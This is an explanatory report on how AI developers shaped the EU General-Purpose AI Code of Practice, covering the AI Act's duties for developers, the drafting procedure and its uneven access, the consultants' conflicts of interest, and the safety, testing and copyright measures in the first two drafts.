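# Frontier AI developers' influence on the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

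## What the Code is and why developers had a stake in it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that build large AI models and offer them in the European Union. A company that follows the Code can cite this when regulators ask whether it meets its duties under the AI Act, the EU's artificial intelligence law, which entered into force in August 2024. Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote the Code between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed them and organised their work. The Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code on 10 July 2025.

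More than a thousand participants contributed to the Code, including the developers ("providers" in the Act) whose conduct it covers. How much those companies shaped the text is still disputed.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists the Safety and Security chapter's ten commitments. These include adopting a Safety and Security Framework that describes how the company manages severe risks, and sending the AI Office a Model Report on a model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market.

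### The models and the duties

Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it can do many different kinds of task competently and other companies can build it into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Some models qualify without meeting these criteria, and others meet them but don't qualify. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation on a decimal number, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on a large dataset typically takes about 10^23 of these operations.

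The European Commission's *Article 51* sets another threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. Regulators presume that a model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and they class it as a model "with systemic risk". Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, that can spread through the many products and users a very capable model reaches. The Commission can also place a model in this class by its own decision. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The law firm Mishcon de Reya judged in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that almost all frontier models were well past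 10^25 by July 2025. The Commission has since put the threshold under review.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. A developer must keep technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the AI Office. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using the AI Office's template. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

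Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full, places further duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

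All of this takes up less than a page of law, and the key terms are open to interpretation. Cybersecurity must be "adequate", and evaluation must reflect "the state of the art". Article 55 does not list the risks a company must look for, set a schedule of tests before release, or specify whether people outside the company should do any of the testing. These details affect a developer's costs because they determine how many staff it needs, how much it must disclose, and whether it has to delay a launch.

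### The December 2023 compromise

The law is this general partly because of how it came about. The Commission's original proposal, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT was not released until November 2022. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to extend the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to general-purpose systems and let the Commission work out the details later. In June 2023, the European Parliament preferred that the law itself set out duties for "foundation models", then the common name for much the same thing. Neither body proposed a code of practice.

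Developers lobbied hard during these months. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Byte by byte* that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. The group also obtained position papers that companies had sent to member states. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts. Meta sent a 134-page table comparing the three institutions' positions, with its own wording in the column meant for the negotiators' agreed text.

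In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing untested binding norms for foundation models. They instead suggested codes of conduct that companies would have to adopt, along with standard information sheets about each model.

The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 kept the duties in the law and made them binding on every developer, which is roughly what the Parliament had wanted. It left the means of meeting them to codes of practice, much like what the three governments had suggested. The negotiators met behind closed doors, so exactly how codes entered the text can only be inferred.

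Corporate Europe Observatory had concluded before the deal that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping out the requirements that foundation models needed. Articles 53 and 55 make that verdict look too strong, and counts of meetings are evidence of access, not results. The final law does match what Microsoft had asked for on one point, since Article 55 does not mention independent experts. The law left whoever drafted the code to decide whether outsiders should test the models, along with nearly every other question of detail.

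### Who may write a code, and who judges it

Article 56 of the Act covers codes of practice but sets out little procedure. The AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" the drawing-up of codes. Under the third paragraph, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the Office may invite all developers of general-purpose models and the relevant national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up". Civil society organisations, academics, other industry and independent experts "may support the process".

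Because of that difference in verbs, the law itself put developers in a stronger position than other participants before the AI Office had organised any meetings. The advantage was limited, because the AI Office "may" invite developers, which gave them no right to take part, let alone a veto. The AI Office must also aim to ensure that a code takes due account of the interests of all parties, including the people whom AI affects. The European Commission's *Recital 116*, a passage of explanatory preamble, uses equally permissive wording for everyone: developers "could be invited", and the AI Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society and experts. Article 56 does not provide for independent chairs to draft the code; the AI Office added that arrangement itself.

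The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months. The delay was a problem because the duties in Articles 53 and 55 would apply from 2 August 2025 whether or not a code existed. Under Article 56, if no code was ready by then, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could set binding "common rules" itself, with a committee of member-state representatives voting on them. Developers would have had no comparable part in writing those rules.

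In 2025, the AI Office had to assess the finished Code jointly with the AI Board, the body in which member states coordinate on the Act. They had to determine whether the Code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their assessment. The Commission and the Board both found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the obligations began to apply, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records.

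The procedure has since changed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which compares the old and new wording, shows that the Commission now makes the assessment alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". The AI Office was always part of the Commission, so the real change is that the Board now advises on the assessment instead of jointly making it. Any future version of the Code will go through the new procedure.

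### What signing does in law

Many descriptions of the Code misstate its legal effect, usually by saying that a company which follows it enjoys a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, this means that authorities must treat the company as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The second sentences of Articles 53(4) and 55(2) grant that presumption to companies that comply with European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the official standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), by the legal scholar Martin Ebers in Verfassungsblog, cites those sentences as if they applied to the Code. Work on harmonised standards for general-purpose models had barely started when Ebers was writing, in April 2025.

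Codes of practice, which appear in the first sentence of Article 53(4), have a weaker effect. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers "may rely on codes of practice" to "demonstrate compliance". But the Code's first stated objective includes the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so a signatory can follow the Code and still, in principle, be in breach of the Act. Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya made this point within two weeks of the Code's publication.

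The Act attaches its consequences to an "approved" code, but Article 56 uses the word "approve" only for a formal implementing act, by which the Commission can give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. Ebers assumed that the Code would have no effect without such an act, but the Commission told companies that they could rely on the Code once the AI Office and the Board had assessed it as adequate.

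A company that does not sign has the same duties as one that does. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. The Commission expects such a company to report its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. It also warns that companies that do not sign may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

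For signatories, the Commission promised to focus on whether they keep their commitments. It also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* points out that these fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

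Even developers that did not intend to sign the Code had good reason to care about its wording. The European Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations", which is formally correct, but the suggested gap analysis uses the Code as a standard even for companies that reject it. Ebers was wrong about the presumption, but his more practical point, that the Code would shape how the Commission reads and enforces the Act, still holds.

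### What developers brought with them

Before the drafting began, several of the largest developers had already published a safety framework, a company policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks. These documents were voluntary, and the companies could rewrite them when they liked. But they were also among the few worked examples of what Article 55 requires, so a drafter looking for "the state of the art" would find much of it in papers written by the regulated companies. Lisa Soder and Ema Prović, policy researchers at the think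 tank interface, describe the Code in *From Code to Compliance* (2025) as the first major attempt to make high-level safety principles enforceable.

### A voluntary code needs signatures

The AI code had a precedent in the EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, which large online platforms signed. Many of those who audited that code thought the companies had done too little, too late. The Commission then pushed for stronger commitments, brought in civil society and pressed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair. A month before drafting of the AI code began, Euronews (2024) recounted this history and reported critics' worry that companies that write their own commitments will settle for the minimum.

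Having independent chairs write the Code, rather than the companies, deals with part of that worry, but companies could still refuse to sign. The chairs could write whatever they thought the Act required, but if the leading developers refused a strict code, the AI Office would have to examine each company's alternative measures one by one, with a new staff and no agreed benchmark. Because the Safety and Security chapter applied to so few companies, every refusal would also be conspicuous. The Commission made the decision to sign more consequential by announcing, in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), that it would publish the list of signatories on 1 August 2025. Soder and Prović argued that success would ultimately depend on the will and capacity to enforce the Code. That could not be tested for more than a year, and in the meantime the list of signatories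 was the result that anyone could check.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, invited every developer to adhere to the code when she presented the final text. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said, as AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports.

Developers also had something to lose by rejecting the Code. They would still be bound by Articles 53 and 55 and would probably face closer scrutiny. If enough of them rejected it, the Commission might write the common rules itself, though it is hard to judge how credible that threat was because the Commission never had to use it. The companies kept leverage after signing, since a signatory may withdraw at any time and the AI Office has to ask the companies to sign again whenever it updates the Code.

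## How the drafting was organised and who had access to the drafters

The European AI Office began recruiting participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) gave developers, other companies, civil society groups, rights holders and academics until 25 August to apply, and allowed nine months for the whole drafting process. The Office ran a public consultation in parallel and planned to base the first draft on the responses.

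Applicants who qualified joined the Plenary, an online assembly of all participants, and chose one or more of its four working groups. The first group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risk. One covered how to identify and assess it, another covered technical measures to reduce it, including cybersecurity, and the last covered how developers should manage risk internally and report serious incidents.

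In each planned round of drafting, the chairs would share a draft, the working groups would discuss it online, and participants would have two weeks to comment in writing. The chairs would then write the next version. After a kick-off meeting on 30 September 2024, the first draft came out on 14 November, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The AI Office had hoped to present the final text in April, at a closing meeting where developers could say whether they expected to use the Code. No other group had a comparable slot on the planned agenda.

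The conditions for joining differed by group. Developers had to show that they operated in the EU or had taken genuine steps towards doing so. They also assessed for themselves, with supporting evidence, whether they met the Act's definition of a provider, and those that did could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Civil society and rights holders' organisations needed a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and proof that they represented a wider group. The AI Office encouraged organisations that represented only themselves to work through an association, so a publishing house would normally have taken part through its trade body, whereas an AI company could join in its own name. Academics took part as individuals and needed only relevant expertise, wherever they lived.

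### The thirteen chairs

The AI Office picked the chairs from academics and independent experts who had volunteered through the same call. It looked for expertise, experience of running large discussions, and independence. Candidates had to have "no financial interest or other interest, which could affect their independence", and to declare any direct or indirect interest in the drafting. The Office said it might publish these declarations. The chairs, like everyone else in the process, worked unpaid.

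| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (transparency) and Alexander Peukert (copyright) | Rishi Bommasani (transparency) and Céline Castets-Renard (copyright) |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar |
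| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel |

Most of the drafting groups' leaders came from universities, according to the biographies in the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a Turing Award winner, was the best known. Peukert is a professor of copyright law in Frankfurt, and Schaake was a member of the European Parliament for ten years. Several leaders of the three risk groups had worked in the small field of AI safety policy. Zacherl and Rajkumar had helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Privitera was lead writer of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which 30 countries support.

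None of the biographies lists a current job at a developer. The independence rule covered interests that candidates held when they applied, so past employment did not disqualify them. Zacherl had previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

The appointments drew criticism for other reasons. Three members of the European Parliament questioned their timing and the candidates' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a critical account on a legal website, objects that some chairs were neither EU citizens nor affiliated with EU institutions. The Commission's list gives an EU nationality for ten of the thirteen, though seven of them worked or studied at universities in North America or Britain, including three at Stanford.

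### How many people took part

The published figures for participation range from nearly 1,000, the attendance at the kick-off meeting, to more than 1,400. In March 2025, the European Commission's web page on the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gave both "nearly 1000" stakeholders and "more than 1000 participants". When the Commission published the Code, it gave the figure as "over 1,000 stakeholders", and IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) repeats this. On the same day, the AI Office thanked participants in a message that put their number at "1400+". CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies, reproduces the message in its post *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

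These numbers probably measure different things. The lower ones count people who registered for the Plenary or attended its first meeting, while the highest looks like a running total for the whole process. The AI Office did not explain how it arrived at 1,400. One guess is that it added the almost 430 responses to the public consultation to the nearly 1,000 people at the kick-off, which gives about that number but would count many participants twice.

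The number of organisations was much smaller, at nearly 400. In its message, the AI Office also mentions 18 meetings open to all categories of participant and more than 1,600 written responses across the three drafts. That is an average of a little over 500 responses per draft, so for each draft, probably at least half of those who had signed up did not comment. The headline figures are therefore a poor measure of how many people contributed to the text.

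### What it was like in the working groups

According to MediaLaws, working group members could give their views on a draft by answering polls during the online meetings, applying to speak, submitting questions through an online form, or filling in a questionnaire afterwards. The groups had about 300 people each, and each meeting had room for ten speakers, who were chosen in advance.

The most detailed description of these meetings is in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German organisation LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. The investigators interviewed participants and obtained confidential papers that developers had sent to governments. Both organisations are campaign groups that were looking for corporate influence, and several of their sources are anonymous. The investigation quotes no chair, and developers appear only through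 documents, public statements and Google's remarks at a meeting with the Commission. However, some of the most specific accounts of the meetings come from named sources, and the Commission's documents confirm the central finding that developers had separate workshops with the chairs.

Participants told the investigators that they could not unmute themselves or write comments during meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, a polling tool, and others upvoted them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said participants could otherwise react to speakers only with emojis.

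Voting on questions favours participants who can organise votes, which was difficult for those who did not know who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, which represents authors' organisations, asked for a full list of individual participants but never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

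Participants also had little time. The deadline to request a speaking slot sometimes fell before they had seen the document under discussion, and the third draft arrived nearly a month late, without notice. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Commission vice-president Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure", calling it "highly inappropriate". On the day the investigation appeared, the council publicly described the process as "flawed" and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). This statement is weak as independent confirmation because the investigators had interviewed the council's officers, among others, but it shows that a named participant was willing to make the criticism in public.

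Everyone faced the same deadlines, but these were harder to meet for organisations with one or two people following the whole process than for companies with large policy departments. An anonymous source at a non-profit said that the large technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society groups combined. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would weaken without them, though one representative worried that their presence let the companies "rubber stamp" the result.

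### The provider workshops

Developers could use all the channels open to other participants, and they also met the chairs in provider workshops. The AI Office had announced these workshops in its July 2024 call, explaining that developers were the "main addressees" of the Code. The table compares what is known about each group's access.

| Group | Ordinary channels | Direct meetings with the chairs |
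|---|---|---|
| Developers | Working groups and written comments | Provider workshops in every drafting round |
| Civil society | Working groups and written comments | One workshop, after the third draft |
| Rights holders | The same, usually through an association | None reported |
| Academics and other experts | The same, as individuals | None reported |
| Member states | The AI Board | Meetings between the chairs and a Board subgroup |

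The first workshop took place behind closed doors on 23 October 2024. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *AI model providers to begin workshop discussions on EU code of practice*, for the news service MLex, that OpenAI, Google and Meta were among those invited. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs led one discussion on systemic risk and another on transparency and copyright. They did so by asking questions, some of them based on developers' responses to the consultation. Chatham House rules applied, so participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it.

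Corporate Europe Observatory cites a reported list of organisations invited to the workshops, though the list does not show who attended or spoke. Fifteen were US companies, nearly half of the total. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. It also included the Japanese investor SoftBank and European developers such as France's Mistral AI and Finland's Silo AI.

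The Commission's schedule lists further workshops in the week of 20 January 2025 and a fourth round in the week of 24 March, so at least one other round must have taken place that the schedule does not show. In late June, the AI Office was planning another workshop, on the final text and the "benefits of signing", according to an internal document that Euronews saw. By then, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) had accused the Commission, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, of giving a few US companies privileged access to the last stage of the drafting.

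The timing of the workshops gave developers a further advantage. The October workshop came three weeks before the first draft. In *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the European Commission described that draft as based on the public consultation and the workshop with developers. Other participants could respond to the consultation and attend the kick-off meeting, but their working groups did not meet to discuss a text until the week of 18 November. In January and March, the schedule put the provider workshops a week after the working groups. Developers could then respond to objections they had already heard in the larger meetings, and they spoke to the chairs shortly before the plenary session that summed up the round.

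The AI Office had promised to offset some of this imbalance by keeping minutes and sharing them with the whole Plenary. The European Commission mentioned them on the web page announcing the call, and in October it promised "high-level" minutes. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received them. In March 2025 the Commission still said that the AI Office was "ensuring transparency into these discussions". If the sources are right, the other participants could not tell which objections the chairs had heard from developers, and so could not answer them. Without minutes, it is also hard to establish which changes began in a workshop.

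Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one after the third draft, but van der Geest said officials told them that only minor changes were possible by then. MediaLaws states that no such workshop took place. Van der Geest is the better source on this point because Article 19 was an active participant and the MediaLaws account gets some of the drafting dates wrong.

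Besides developers, a few other outsiders could question the chairs directly. Member states' representatives met them through a subgroup of the AI Board, once in the same week as the January workshops, and the European Parliament invited the chairs and the AI Office to a meeting on 11 December 2024. These bodies, however, had a formal or political role in the Act, and Microsoft and Google had also sent position papers to governments. Corporate Europe Observatory used those papers to identify what the two companies wanted changed in the second draft, including its treatment of illegal discrimination.

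### Whether the access was unfair

The companies saw themselves as the weaker side. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls the second draft overly prescriptive and describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

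Google was right that developers made up fewer than one in ten of the participating organisations, and a poll or a vote on questions would have reflected that. But the chairs decided what went into the text, and the thirty or so developers met with them repeatedly, while the other 350 organisations each had at most one meeting. The industry paper's description of the chairs is imprecise. It fits Privitera, who founded a policy non-profit in Berlin, much better than it fits Peukert or Samwald, but it does reflect the fact that nobody employed by a developer drafted the text.

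The Commission rejected the investigation's conclusions. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, for Euronews, that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had equal chances to contribute, using "the same channels". His claim about equal chances is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which offered developers workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". It may be accurate for the surveys and working groups, where the formal rules were the same for everyone. The Commission would have had a stronger case if it had admitted that developers were offered these additional workshops and defended the decision.

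There is a reasonable defence of the developer workshops. The Act gives developers a special role in drawing up codes, and the AI Office had announced the workshops before anyone applied. The chairs also needed information that only developers had, such as how long a safety evaluation takes or which records a company already keeps, and this would have been hard to gather in a meeting of several hundred people. Confidentiality is a weaker reason than it first appears, since each developer's competitors were in the same workshop.

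The need to get companies to sign the Code also mattered. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign, and thought the drafters wanted to give them just enough to get their signatures. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given developers direct access.

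These arguments justify holding workshops with developers, but they don't justify leaving other participants without the minutes, if that happened, or making civil society wait for its own meeting until the chairs were on their last revision. The AI Office could have fixed both problems without making the workshops less useful to the chairs. Tight deadlines and a small staff may be part of the explanation, but the Commission did not offer that explanation in its public reply.

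### The consultants and the Ombudsman complaint

The AI Office also hired a consortium to help, led by the French consultancy Wavestone and including the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The Commission made the award under a 2022 framework contract, which lets it order services as it needs them.

All three had links to companies the Code would cover. Wavestone announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It received a Microsoft Partner of the Year award at the end of 2024, while it was working for the AI Office. It was also a partner of Amazon's cloud business and had worked with Google's. Accenture, a much larger consultancy, bought Intellera in April 2024 and describes itself as "a key partner" of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS's corporate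 members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Corporate members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year for access to its task forces on EU policy and some input into its research priorities.

An earlier report stated that Wavestone had no developers of general-purpose models among its clients. This is consistent with the findings about its partnerships, because a consultancy that helps customers install Microsoft's products may be paid by those customers but still has a commercial interest in Microsoft's success. Wavestone and Accenture earn money when companies adopt AI products, while CEPS receives membership fees from technology firms among many other members, which is common among Brussels think tanks.

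How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. The July 2024 call mentioned contractors for "logistical and administrative tasks, such as consolidating inputs". Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium managed relations with participants, handled external communications, collected questions for meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. Most of this is office work, but summarising is more sensitive because whoever writes a summary decides which objections stand out. The chairs were busy and unpaid, and with more than 1,600 responses to get through, they may have relied on the summaries. The investigation gives no example of a slanted summary and no evidence that the consultants wrote any of the Code. Wavestone would not say which tasks it performed, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not reply.

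Under EU budget rules, the Commission must reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its ability to do the work impartially. The Commission had asked bidders whether they had any such interests, but the consortium's answer is not publicly known. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion and that ties to companies do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He considered the arrangement "not illegal" but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. He also thought it important to find out whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

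On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They said that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reported that the complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera, which the two groups accused of having a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. The groups argued that the Commission should have refused the two companies the contract.

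The groups cited a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy work to companies with a stake in the market concerned. This was probably the case of the asset manager BlackRock. The previous Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found that the Commission had not done enough to rule out legitimate doubts about a conflict of interest when it gave the company a contract. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been more vigilant in the BlackRock case* reports that she nevertheless found no maladministration. If that is the precedent, it supports the groups' concern but suggests that a breach would be hard to prove.

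No outcome of the complaint is publicly known as of December 2026. In spring 2026, Anjinho described three open inquiries into AI, none of them about the consultants' contract (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). She may have rejected the complaint without opening an inquiry, or closed the file before then. One of the three inquiries concerned possible gaps between the Code and the Act, including on reporting energy consumption. In October 2026, Anjinho closed an inquiry on energy data by encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's objectives (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

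## What the first two drafts asked of developers, November and December 2024

The chairs started work in October 2024 and had a text ready by 14 November. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) runs to 36 pages and contains 22 "measures", most of them divided into sub-measures. Five, on documentation and copyright, apply to every developer, and the other 17 apply only to developers of models with systemic risk. The chairs also planned a third layer, key performance indicators, to show whether a company had carried out a measure, but had not had time to write it. They described the draft as "light in detail" and filled it with boxes of open questions.

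The part on systemic risk already had the basic design of the final Code. A developer would adopt a Safety and Security Framework that sorted dangerous capabilities into levels of severity and matched safeguards to each level. At one or more of these levels, the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The developer would also write a report on each model's tests and safeguards, and base its decisions about further development and release on that report. The chairs first called this the Safety and Security Report and renamed it the Model Report in December.

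### The first risk list

Six risks appear in the first draft as ones that developers "will treat" as systemic:

- offensive cyber capabilities
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over autonomous models
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation
- large-scale discrimination

Developers "may identify further systemic risks" beyond those on the main list, such as major accidents, mass surveillance, and harm to public health, democratic processes or the environment. The chairs asked participants which risks to add to the main list, and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

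Several civil society groups replied that the list had the wrong priorities. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the list neglected documented harm to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) recommended seven additions, including environmental impact, worker displacement and broad effects on fundamental rights. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) wanted an explicit entry for "fundamental rights violations at scale".

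### Testing, publication and copyright in November

The Act had left external evaluation open. In the first draft, the chairs proposed that developers "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office or other external evaluators. They were clearly unsure how far to take this, and asked when such testing would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", who would count as a suitable evaluator, and how the Code should allow for the evaluation industry's immaturity.

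Developers would also have to send each report to the AI Office before making the decision it concerned, in particular before putting a model on the market. The draft did not give the Office power to stop a release, but it required each Framework to state when a decision would "have input or require authorisation from external actors", and it named the AI Office as one such actor. A company worried about needing a regulator's permission to launch could find some basis for that worry in this requirement.

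The chairs wanted developers to publish their Frameworks and reports. Developers could remove information that would substantially increase systemic risk if published, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. The chairs asked how burdensome this would be, given that many developers already published model cards or system cards, which describe a model and summarise its test results.

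The copyright measures covered training data and model output. Developers' web crawlers, which collect pages for training, would have to obey robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers may not copy from a website. A developer that also ran a search engine would have to ensure that opting out of crawling did not make a site harder to find. Developers would take reasonable measures to avoid crawling pirated sources and carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for another party's dataset. The chairs also encouraged developers to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns particular works so closely that it can reproduce them, and to make business customers promise to prevent repeated infringing output.

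### Performance indicators and other new demands

The AI Office received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and the chairs also considered what developers had told them in workshops. The second draft came out on 19 December, only three weeks after the deadline for comments. The chairs said they had concentrated on clarifications and detail, and warned that changes in this draft might not survive into the final Code.

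The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) is 66 pages long, nearly twice the length of the first draft, and groups its measures under 21 commitments. It also contains dozens of performance indicators, many with numerical targets. The chairs called the whole set preliminary and labelled most of those in the systemic-risk part "potential", so the indicators were proposals for discussion more than settled requirements.

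The most striking indicator concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do in a test, for instance by giving it tools or extra training. It tracks the "average percentage of engineering hours spent on model elicitation" for tests of the highest risks, "as compared to the largest internal non-safety project (target: 75%)". The intended comparison is unclear. The measure that the indicator belongs to calls for developers to roughly match the elicitation effort on their leading non-safety research projects, but read literally, the indicator could compare elicitation with all the engineering work on the company's largest project, which would be far more demanding.

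Another indicator is the "percentage of internal staff hours spent on exploratory safety research". The target is 10% of all research hours for larger companies and zero for small ones and those that release only open-source models. Both indicators would have affected how a company divided its staff between safety and other work, which Article 55 does not address.

Other targets are hard to verify or easy to meet. For the highest risks, 80% of evaluations should be state of the art, meaning that most AI safety researchers would accept the methods as among the best available. The chairs did not explain how to determine what most researchers think. Another indicator is whether a company's reviews of its own Framework "yield a positive result", which gives the company a reason to review itself leniently.

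The second draft also made reviews more frequent. In November, the chairs had proposed that companies check once a year whether their Framework was adequate and whether they were following it. The second draft proposed an adequacy assessment at least every six months and, six months after each model's release, a check on whether the company had followed the Framework. Companies would send each adequacy assessment to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The chairs kept the first draft's requirement to reassess released models at least every six months, and added an indicator under which companies would repeat all evaluations relevant to the highest risks and half of those relevant to lower risks.

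In November the chairs had asked which security standards should apply, and in December they chose one. Developers would protect unreleased models to SL3, the third level on a scale devised by the US research organisation RAND. This means being able to stop theft by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders. The draft listed precautions such as encrypting stored models, checking the backgrounds of staff who can reach them, and hiring accredited outsiders to review security. It encouraged, but did not require, companies that expected attacks by states to go further.

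The terms of access for external evaluators became more detailed. Developers would give evaluators enough time, information and computing power, and work towards letting more of them examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. After release, developers of closed models would offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who tested the model in good faith and followed agreed rules. The indicators suggest access within 30 days of a request, and freedom to publish findings after 60 days' notice.

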